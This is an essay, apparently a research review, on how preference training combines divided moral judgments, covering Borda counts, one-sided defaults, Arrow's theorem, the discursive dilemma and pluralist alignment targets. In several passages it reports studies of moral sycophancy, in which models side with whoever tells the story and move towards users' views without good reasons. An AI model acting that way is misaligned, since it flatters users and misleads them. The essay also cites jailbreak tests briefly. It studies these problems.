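Developers fit the preference model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, as though all the comparisons came from one slightly erratic person. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the comparisons come from different people. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the preference model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or instructions. They proved that, when there is hidden context, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by the average share of comparisons each wins against the alternatives.

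Suppose a user's brother has lied to the police, and the user asks what to do. Raters compare three answers:

- A: report him.
- B: urge him to correct his statement.
- C: keep quiet.

The 60% of raters who put honesty first rank the answers A, B, C. The 40% who put loyalty first rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
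| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B wins, although 60% of the raters put A first and A beats each of the others head to head. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each answer's comparison with itself as half a win, which gives scores of 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30 and leaves the order unchanged.) *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that social choice theorists have long known that a Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head.

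The reason lies in how the scores are fitted. If *s* stands for an answer's score, then at the best fit every answer *a* satisfies

Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ₐ − *s*ₓ)) = Σ P(*a* over *x*),

where both sums run over all the other answers *x*. The left side is the total of the win rates that the scores predict for *a*, and the right side is the total that *a* really achieved. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher real total, which means a higher Borda count. In the example, the best-fitting scores put B 0.31 points above A, and A 1.24 points above C. The fitted model predicts that raters will prefer A to B 42% of the time, when in fact 60% of them do.

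The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and scores that can take any value. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless variations on an answer and changes during training.

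### An average that looks like wisdom

Answer B would have won with the same rankings whatever its content, because the preference model never receives the raters' reasons. So although B seems to respect both honesty and loyalty, its win doesn't show that it is the work of a moral creole.

B also fails the test of adding raters, because it leads only while honesty-first raters make up less than two thirds of the total. The preference model scores B highest when their share is 66% and A highest when it is 67%, even though nobody has offered a new argument. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the honesty-first raters claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a known property of Borda counts.

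The vote also doesn't measure how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. Preference training would teach the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone do not always contain enough information to recover the average strength of people's preferences, so no method that uses only comparisons can fully fix this. They also warn that giving weight to strong feelings could hand control to whoever holds the most extreme views.

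Averaging can produce a flip even when every rater is consistent. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. If one wording of the question leads the model to write some "keep quiet" answers for raters to compare and another does not, a preference model that treats the two wordings as different prompts will favour B for the first and A for the second. The assistant would then contradict itself about the brother, although neither the raters nor the pre-training text had done so on this question. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, but researchers could check by giving raters the same list of answers under every wording.

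### How a small majority becomes a dominant default

The scores only rank the answers. How far the assistant abandons the losing answer depends on the next stage, in which developers adjust it to earn higher scores but usually penalise it for moving too far from the model it started as. For any two answers, the ideal result is

new odds = old odds × e^(*β* × gap between their scores),

where *β* is a setting that developers choose. A larger *β* means a weaker penalty.

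Suppose raters compare only two answers and 75% of them prefer the first. The fitted gap is log 3, or about 1.1 points. If the starting model gave the two answers equal odds, the trained assistant gives the majority's answer 75% of the time at *β* = 1, matching the raters' split, and 99.6% of the time at *β* = 5. If only 55% of raters prefer the first answer, the assistant gives it 73% of the time at *β* = 5 and 98% at *β* = 20. An assistant that nearly always gives the same answer is therefore poor evidence that the raters agreed.

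*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests what happens to an outlook when a model is trained towards the opposite one. The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The answers reflect opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, including individualism against collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, making twelve copies per model. They then tested the copies on questions left out of training, including every question about work and family.

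The researchers measured the default, steerability (the share of questions on which the model gives each side's answer when told to) and recognition (the share on which it can identify which answer belongs to each side). The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1, which they trained directly on the favoured answers. The last column shows the results after they further trained the same copies only to recognise each side's answers.

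| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default carried over to new subjects, and the model favored the trained side on 99% of questions about work and family. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 also developed one-sided defaults and became harder to steer.

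The fall to 0.9% overstates how much the models had lost. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked for free-form replies, the Llama copies could still argue for the other side when told to. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side, their scores fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The quick recovery after recognition training also suggests that the other outlook was still there but hard to elicit. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer from one task to the other.

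The researchers ran a smaller version of the experiment with survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. These questions are closer to a conflict between moral outlooks than planning a holiday is. Before this training, Llama already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions, and it could answer as either group when instructed on only 46%. Training it towards one group reduced the 46% to 31%. A model can therefore start out favouring one side's answers and be hard to prompt into giving the other's.

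### What divided raters did to the default

All of that training used unanimous data. Dierking and colleagues also trained preference models on divided data and used them to train Llama. At the strongest setting, Llama's default was on the majority's side for 93% of questions when the data was split 75–25, about the same as with unanimous data (92%). With a 55–45 split, it was on the majority's side for 70% of questions.

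The measure behind these results counts only which answer is likelier on each question. A model that gave the majority's answer 51% of the time on every question would score 100%, and so would one that reproduced the 75–25 split exactly. The results are therefore consistent with either an average of the outlooks or a complete win for the majority. The formula for the new odds gives a better reason to expect a complete win at strong settings, because it turns even small gaps in score into near certainty.

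The simulated disagreement was also random, unlike real moral disagreement. The researchers reversed the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions, so the minority had no outlook for the preference model to learn. Loyalty-first raters would disagree with other raters mostly on questions about family and friends. A preference model might learn that pattern and favour loyalty on those questions and honesty elsewhere. This might be the beginning of a creole, or just a record of which side was in the majority on each subject.

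When training was weak, with *β* at 20 or below, the default tended to stay on the side Llama had favoured from the start, even when the preference data favoured the other. A dominant outlook may therefore come from pre-training and survive because post-training was too weak to change it. The evidence is shaky, since at *β* = 10 the models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%.

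### Creole, average or victory?

The copies that Dierking and colleagues trained on one side's answers are clear cases of victory. These copies applied a stable rule to new subjects, as a creole would, but the rule was one side's, and they could seldom identify what the other side would say. The Borda result describes an average. Neither study found a creole or looked for one, since neither asked the models to explain when one value should give way to the other.

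The effect on commercial assistants is less clear, because their developers combine many kinds of training and rarely publish the raters' choices. Gemma 4 31B's single outlook on the pedestrian dilemmas, for example, could be any of the three.

A controlled experiment could separate them. A researcher would write two sets of comparisons, one from imaginary raters who put honesty first and one from imaginary raters who put loyalty first, and include reasons with some of the choices. The researcher would then train several copies of a model on 55–45, 65–35 and 75–25 mixtures of the two sets. If the verdicts on new cases follow the mixture, the model has learned an average. If all the copies adopt the honesty rule and can no longer state the loyalty rule, the honesty outlook has replaced the loyalty outlook. A creole would appear as a rule that neither group of raters held, that covers cases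 neither group saw, and that stays much the same across the mixtures. Training other copies without the reasons would show whether verdicts alone can produce one.

Dierking and colleagues propose a different remedy for one-sided defaults. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises the score while keeping the model close to that target. They prove that the ideal result changes how often each perspective appears but not the mix of answers within each perspective. In early tests with Llama, the method moved answers on one cultural dimension closer to the chosen mix while the model learned a one-sided preference on another.

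This preserves variety but sacrifices some consistency. If the target for the question about the brother were 60% honesty and 40% loyalty, two runs of the same prompt would give different answers 48% of the time. The practical version doesn't require this because it applies the target to all the questions on a dimension together, so the model can answer each one the same way every time. But the wording of a question could still determine which perspective the model adopts. A model could meet the target perfectly by condemning the lie whenever the prompt mentions "the truth" and excusing it whenever the prompt mentions "my brother".

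### Rewarding better arguments

Developers could instead train for good moral reasoning and hope that consistency follows. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained Gemma-4 4B on 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. For each dilemma and assigned theory, the model wrote eight arguments and judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 56 judgments. If swapping the order changed which argument the model preferred, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more often earned a higher reward.

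The table shows how the model did on other tests before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options change places, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Moral sycophancy here means siding with whoever tells the story, and so agreeing with both parties to a quarrel when each gives their own account. The model's answers became much less sensitive to the order of the options, but it still agreed with both parties almost as often as before. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the premise that is easiest to find, which is the one in the prompt.

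If that is right, this kind of training could worsen inherited fragmentation while improving a common measure of consistency. Unlike the order of the options, the framing of a problem is often tied to a moral tradition. A model that accepts framings more readily would be more likely to reason from rights when the user mentions rights, and from welfare when the user mentions welfare.

The improvement did not extend to every change of order. When the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, swapping their order reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. Worked examples in the prompt also had mixed effects. Without any training, four examples chosen for the purpose cut moral sycophancy to 26.8% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

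The experiment trained one small model once in each of three configurations, and the same pattern appeared in all three. The framing scores come from language models acting as judges. A larger judge confirmed the increase, but the two judges' scores for individual replies agreed only weakly. The figures for order, sycophancy and fables did not depend on a judge.

### Conflicts in the written rules

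Some inconsistency may come from the instructions that developers write, either for raters or for the model. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues on a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The preference model is trained on the choices alone, without any record of which instruction the rater was following.

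Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one preference model on the helpfulness half of the data, one on the harmlessness half, and one on both. They tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined model. On ordinary requests, the harmlessness model identified the answer people found more helpful 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, while the combined model did so 68.2% of the time.

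The combined data would contain conflicts even if every rater had the same moral outlook and the pre-training text had no conflicts, because the raters followed different instructions. Whether a request gets a helpful answer or a safe one may then depend on which instruction raters followed when they compared answers to similarly worded requests.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a way to detect such conflicts. Their preference model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the range is wide when raters would judge the answer very differently. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. In another version, ranking answers by a score near the bottom of their range reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32.1%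 to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. The method shows that a hidden factor divides the judgments but does not identify that factor.

A model's written specification can contain the same kind of conflict, for instance between unranked rules about respecting users' choices and protecting them from harm. When a user asks for advice on a ten-day fast, the model may apply the rule about choices if the user stresses that it is their own body, and the rule about harm if they mention dizziness. Dierking and colleagues observe that following a specification requires identifying which of its rules applies.

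Stout might regard such a specification as a moral Esperanto, his term, according to *Forester, Bricoleur, and Country Bumpkin*, for a system like Kant's that aims to be free of every particular tradition. But rules about choice and protection use words that people have long disputed, so a short list of such rules is more likely to keep the old conflicts than to escape them.

Developers can stress-test a specification by searching for situations in which two of its rules require opposite answers. A method that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues applied to novels would suit this. A language model translated each candidate dilemma into logical statements describing the situation and two duties. A program then checked whether each duty could be fulfilled alone but not both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The method treats every duty as absolute, so it can find a clash between two rules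 but cannot show whether one outweighs the other. Someone would still have to check whether the specification ranks them.

A researcher could measure how many flips such clashes cause by training two copies of the same pre-trained model, one on the original specification and one on a version that ranks the conflicting rules. Both copies share the same pre-training text, so a difference between their flip rates must come from post-training. But ranking the rules might also suppress a conflict inherited from that text, so the researcher should repeat the test with rules that no moral tradition has argued over, such as "never use more than fifty words" and "always mention every side effect". If a model trained on those two rules switches between them when a question about medicine is reworded, and a copy trained with the rules ranked does not, the unranked rules are enough to explain the switching.

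## Whether combined judgments can give a model coherent values to follow

Preference training already combines many people's moral judgments, but how it combines them is mostly a side effect of the statistics. Developers could instead choose a method and use the result as an alignment target (the values, rules or procedure they train a model to follow). They would then have to answer whether the combined judgments can be consistent with one another, whether anything justifies them if they can, and whether a model needs a single consistent ranking at all.

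A developer who adopts one rater's opinions and ignores everyone else's will get values as consistent as that rater's, but nobody else has a reason to accept them. The choice of method for combining judgments also can't repair poor inputs. As Spizzirri (2026) notes in *The Specification Trap*, a recorded choice made on a whim looks the same as one made from conviction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) discusses stricter standards for inputs, such as accepting a value only if it is connected to real human situations and practices. This would keep out passing trends, but values that meet the standard can still conflict.

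### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known result about combining people's rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard version. A finite number of people each rank the same list of options, with ties allowed, and a procedure turns their rankings into a combined result. Arrow proposed five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
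- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers A to B, the result puts A strictly above B.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If everyone ranks A against B the same way in two sets of rankings, the two results also rank A against B the same way.

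The theorem is that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting on each pair violates only the social ordering condition, because it can produce Condorcet's cycles, and the Borda count violates only independence.

The proof uses Condorcet's pattern against every other procedure. Suppose a group always gets its way, so that the result puts one option above another whenever all its members do. By weak Pareto, everybody together is such a group. Divide the group into two parts, G and H, and suppose people rank three options like this:

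- G: A, B, C
- H: B, C, A
- everyone else: C, A, B

G and H both prefer B to C, so the combined ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, G has prevailed over everyone else, because only G prefers A to C. If it doesn't, C ranks at least as high as A, so B ranks above A and H has prevailed over everyone else. By independence, whichever group prevailed would do so on that pair whatever anyone thought of the remaining option, and a similar argument extends its power to every pair. A smaller group therefore always gets its way. Repeatedly dividing the group like this eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

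Dropping any one condition avoids the contradiction, at a price.

| Condition dropped | What becomes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting works for an odd number of people whose preferences follow one scale, such as milder to harsher punishment | It can fail when people disagree along more than one scale |
| Social ordering | The result can contain ties that are not transitive | Some group decides whenever its members agree, and each member has a veto |
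| Weak Pareto | The developer can write a fixed ranking in advance | The ranking can go against a unanimous preference |
| Non-dictatorship | One person's ranking becomes the result | Other people's preferences count only where that person is indifferent |
| Independence | The Borda count and other points systems work | A third option can reverse the order of two others, and people can gain by misreporting |

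Arrow's procedures are also limited to rankings, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. If an odd number of people instead grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", ranking the options by their middle grade meets suitably restated versions of all five conditions. But the graders must mean the same thing by "acceptable". If their standards can differ widely, a closely related impossibility result applies. Measuring how strongly people feel likewise helps only if someone can compare the strength of different people's feelings.

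Arrow's theorem may not apply to a single person weighing several values. The theorem is about combining different people's rankings of the same options, but one could instead combine rankings by welfare, by loyalty and by honesty. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to this use of the theorem because people can change how they rank the options, while each value gives only one ranking of them. A method for weighing values therefore need not handle every possible combination of rankings. Her objection doesn't help a developer who combines the opinions of raters or living traditions, because raters and members of traditions do change their minds.

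Other versions of the theorem apply to a single set of rankings and replace independence with a condition called neutrality. Under neutrality, if every value ranks A against B as it ranks C against D, the combined ranking must treat the two pairs alike. Most people would reject this condition for moral values. Honesty and loyalty conflict over both a white lie and perjury, but someone might sensibly favour loyalty in the first case and honesty in the second because more is at stake. Making that distinction requires judging how much of one value makes up for a loss of the other, and people who argue from incommensurable premises have no shared standard for doing so.

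### Three judges and a broken promise

Combining yes-or-no judgments causes a similar problem, which the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) called the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, they studied groups that must answer several connected questions, such as a court deciding whether there was a contract, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the defendant is liable.

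In a moral version, a man tells his dying father that he will keep the family farm. Years later he sells it to pay for an operation that will let his daughter walk without pain. Three judges consider the sale.

| | Did the sale break a promise? | Is breaking a promise always wrong? | Was the sale wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
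| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 2 thinks the daughter's need justified breaking the promise. Judge 3 thinks the man was comforting his father and never promised anything. Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another: the sale broke a promise, breaking promises is always wrong, and the sale was not wrong. A model that learned the majority's answer to each question would repeat this contradiction. The contradiction comes entirely from counting votes, but a researcher might mistake it for fragmentation inherited from the training text. Comparing the model's answers with those of individual raters would reveal the mistake.

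List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people whose questions include two independent claims and whether both are true. Every member answers all the questions, consistently, and accepts whatever follows from their own answers. No procedure can guarantee the same for the group while meeting three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure accepts every combination of answers from such members.
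- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member gave which answers.
- **Systematicity.** The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

A companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, describes this theorem and Arrow's as related, though neither is a trivial consequence of the other.

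Relaxing systematicity is often the most practical solution. The judges could vote on the promise and the rule and then deduce the verdict, which makes the sale wrong. They could also vote only on the verdict, which makes the sale permissible, so whoever chooses the method may choose the outcome. People also disagree about which claims should serve as premises. Judge 2 might be surer that the sale was permissible than of any general rule about promises, and therefore treat the verdict as evidence against the rule.

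The group could instead limit which combinations of answers it has to handle. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority voting gives consistent answers if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of members, the group's answers are then those of the person in the middle. The three judges can't form such a line because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Discussion might bring people closer to this pattern, though List and Pettit note that its ability to produce convergence is disputed.

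Giving up anonymity means that members no longer have an equal say. Someone is appointed to settle the contradictions, much as directors do for a company, perhaps with a right of appeal.

The remaining practical option is to leave some questions unanswered. If there are *k* questions and the group accepts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it, the accepted answers can't contradict one another. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject each accepted answer, so even if the group answers all *k* questions, at least one member, whose own judgments are consistent, accepts every answer. But the threshold rises quickly with the number of questions. Three questions require more than two thirds support, so the three judges would have to be unanimous and would answer none of them. Twenty questions require more than 95% support, and a model trained on the result would learn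 few answers to disputed cases.

### Can incommensurable premises have weights?

A method that avoided all these contradictions would still need a justification. Suppose a developer gives the promise a weight of 30 and the daughter's health a weight of 70. A strict Kantian holds that no amount of welfare can outweigh the duty to keep a promise, so a developer who chooses any finite weight assumes that the Kantian is wrong. A developer who instead gives the promise absolute priority assumes that the utilitarian is wrong. Equal weights are no more neutral, because the developer still has to decide how much health is equal to one promise.

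Spizzirri draws on Berlin to argue that there are no correct weights to discover, so more data won't help. He argues that developers only postpone the problem if they try to avoid weights by keeping the values separate and discarding just those options that are worse than another on some value and better on none. To act, the system must still pick one of the remaining options, either by using hidden weights, by choosing arbitrarily, or by asking a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale.

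Ruth Chang, whose idea of options being on a par might apply to Ana and Ben, argues that comparison doesn't require a common scale. Chang's best-known example asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Suppose neither seems more creative. If they were exactly equal, any improvement would break the tie, but a slightly more creative Mozart would still not clearly beat Michelangelo. So they are not equal. Mozart was plainly more creative than a dreadful painter, though, and we can imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, that leads from the dreadful one to Michelangelo. Chang thinks such a small improvement can't make a painter incomparable with Mozart if the previous painter was comparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equal, Chang concludes that they are on a par.

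Critics compare this argument to the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to matter but removing enough does. John Broome, for instance, explains such cases by saying that it is vague which option is better.

Even so, people seem to make such comparisons. Almost everyone would condemn the man for selling the farm to buy a slightly nicer car but forgive him for selling it to save his daughter's life. They don't need an exchange rate between promises and health to reach either verdict. In some cases between these two, selling and keeping may be on a par.

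Chang's argument is a good answer to the claim that things can't be compared without a common scale, but it helps less with disputes between traditions. Chang holds that people always compare things in some respect, such as creativity, and a Kantian and a utilitarian don't agree on which respect to use when comparing a promise with a child's health. A developer would still have to choose a standpoint. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a pluralist view that every system design rests on political choices that put some people's values ahead of others'.

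Parity can also be risky for a model that acts on its own. Suppose keeping the farm is on a par with selling it for either $200,000 or $210,000. A model that treats options on a par as interchangeable might turn down $210,000 for the farm, then sell it for $200,000 and end up $10,000 worse off. It can avoid such losses without a complete ranking if it remembers the options it has declined and never accepts a worse version of one of them.

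### Four alignment targets for one dilemma

Suppose that before the sale, the man asks a model whether he may sell the farm. Developers could train the model towards any of four targets, and what counts as an inconsistent answer depends on the target.

| Target | What the model tells him | Which later changes are errors | What the target gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined ranking | To sell, or to keep the farm | Any change of verdict on the same facts | The views that lost when the developer combined them |
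| A set of permitted answers | He may sell or keep it, but may not sell it secretly and lie to his sister | Forbidding a permitted choice, or permitting a forbidden one | A verdict between the permitted choices |
| Answers relative to a named tradition or community | What Catholic or utilitarian ethics, for example, advises | A change while the tradition stays the same, unless it accepts both answers | A single answer for everyone |
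| An agreed procedure for handling disagreement | The reasons on each side and its own view, which he can challenge | A change of view without a new reason | Any guarantee of reaching a verdict |

Of the four, only a combined ranking always gives the man an answer about what to do. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* criticises a related system that merges the recommendations of several moral perspectives into one response, using weights learned from similar cases. It objects that careful thought can change what a case is about, so that weights learned in advance no longer fit. For instance, if the man found a letter in which his father released him from the promise, any weight on keeping the promise would be irrelevant.

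The same paper proposes a system that can permit several answers to the same question. A universal moral threshold excludes indefensible positions. Above the threshold, conflicting positions can be acceptable, and communities can add their own priorities. This fits the view that some conflicts have no single right answer, but setting the threshold is itself a moral judgment. Judge 1, for example, would put selling the farm below it.

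*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting communities customise their AI systems, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. People would choose the goals that a system helps them pursue, because a single official idea of the good life could become paternalistic. But people from different communities still have to live together. If the man's sister belongs to a church that forbids the sale, a model could give each of them an answer faithful to their own tradition and leave the dispute unresolved. People can also choose a tradition because it permits what they already want to do.

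A model can meet a target that only requires it to represent many views by agreeing with every user. If half of users hope to sell their farms and half hope to keep them, its answers would reflect the full range of opinion, yet no user would hear a different view. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) therefore argue that in conversation a model should state the limits of any view it expresses, point out conflicts of value, and change its position only for a reason, not because the user insists. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for doing so.

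These habits amount to a procedure that people who disagree about the farm could still agree to. But someone has to decide which reasons for changing one's mind are good, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that this is disputed too. For example, a Kantian may not regard the daughter's pain as a reason to reconsider the promise.

Any target can also go out of date. Spizzirri imagines an assistant trained to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. The assistant later builds such a close relationship with users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. These approvals still count as consent under the original definition, because nobody had needed to distinguish approval from free approval when it was written. Spizzirri concludes that a specification must stay open to revision. A procedure can allow for this more easily than a fixed ranking, although the developer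 could revise the ranking too.

### How one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre would let rival moral views compete rather than combine them. The competition begins with what he calls an epistemological crisis, in which people can no longer make sense of events by their usual standards. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 1977) gives the everyday example of someone who believes that his employers value him highly and is suddenly fired. He needs a new account of his time there that also explains why he misread it.

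*MacIntyre narrative rationality and faith* explains that a tradition makes progress by solving the problems that arise within its own point of view, and falls into crisis when it can't. To defeat it, a rival has to solve those problems, explain why the older tradition couldn't, and show why the older view, in MacIntyre's words, "could have remained credible" until then.

Suppose a community believes that people must always keep a promise to a dying parent and that parents must do everything they can for a sick child. Its own beliefs then conflict in the case of the farm. Aquinas held that a change in circumstances can excuse someone from a promise, so a Thomist could argue that the man's promise assumed that nobody in the family would badly need the money. This would remove the conflict and explain why the exceptionless rule had seemed right, since circumstances seldom change so much. If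 members of the community find that this solves their problem, they have a reason to give up the rule even if they weren't already Thomists.

A contest between traditions differs from aggregation because nobody counts votes or assigns weights. A tradition with a few thousand followers can defeat one with millions, and the winning view need not be a compromise. The contest is decided by the losing side's own standards, so it doesn't require a neutral scale. It does require reasons and a history of earlier attempts, which a collection of verdicts doesn't contain.

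The process may also produce no winner. Two traditions could each go on solving their own problems indefinitely, and a strict Kantian might see no problem in the farm case. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) reports and rejects a stronger objection from some critics, that MacIntyre's theory either conflicts with his own idea of rationality or relies on the standards of his own tradition, and so fails to escape relativism. In MacIntyre's favour, the losing side already recognises the problems in question. But a tradition might solve its rivals' problems without explaining their past mistakes, and it is fair to ask why every tradition should accept a test that also requires this explanation.

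Developers can't directly turn this process into a training target. A model could search a tradition's writings for problems its members admit they haven't solved, and suggest solutions from elsewhere. But on MacIntyre's account, the members themselves have to judge whether a suggestion works, and that may take generations.

### How systematic must a model's values be?

The case for requiring coherence rests largely on trust. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (Queloz, 2025) argues that people decide whether to accept a claim partly by checking how well it fits with their other beliefs and with the reasons offered for it. A model that invents new reasons for every answer fails this check, even if each reason sounds good.

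Fairness is another reason to want coherence, because we expect judges and hospital ethics committees to show that their decisions follow from principles they apply to everyone. Otherwise, a person who lost out could not tell whether the decision was biased. Queloz adds that a speaker who is completely indifferent to contradictions hardly seems to have beliefs.

One objection is that norms of coherence don't apply to language models. A model is supposed to learn its training data, and the data is incoherent, so it is unclear why the model should be coherent. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises this problem but concludes that the norms do apply to some language models. The objection is reasonable for a model that has only had pre-training, but it is weak for an assistant, because developers build assistants for people to use, and Queloz's arguments depend on what those people need.

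A more serious objection is that trust doesn't require a complete ranking. People can trust a judge who admits that a case is close, as long as the judge treats similar cases alike and doesn't change position without reason. They would be unwise to trust a fanatic, however coherent. The model that advises the man about the farm could therefore leave the choice open and keep his trust, but it would lose that trust if it told him that promises always bind and told his sister that they don't.

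Queloz concludes that the need for systematic thought depends on the model, its purpose and its users. A model that suggests plots to a novelist can contradict itself freely, while one that helps someone examine their own principles needs to detect contradictions but doesn't have to derive every verdict from a few axioms. Being systematic also involves trade-offs, since covering more cases may require more principles, and a general principle may conflict with judgments people are unwilling to give up.

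Choosing target values for a model does not guarantee that it will follow them. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that current architectures do not enforce systematicity in any domain, and that the trouble Queloz finds in moral reasoning is only a symptom of this. Queloz is more hopeful. Raters tend to mark down incoherent replies, so post-training indirectly rewards coherence within a reply, although models still contradict themselves between conversations.

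The hardest case is still the system that has to give the kidney to Ana or Ben. If their claims are on a par, the system could hold a lottery under a rule the hospital publishes in advance. Spizzirri regards arbitrary tie-breaking as giving up the claim to be aligned with human values. But a lottery treats neither patient's claim as stronger, and people with different moral premises might accept it as fair to both. They would first have to agree that the claims are close enough for a lottery, and a utilitarian who thinks Ana's claim is clearly stronger would not agree.
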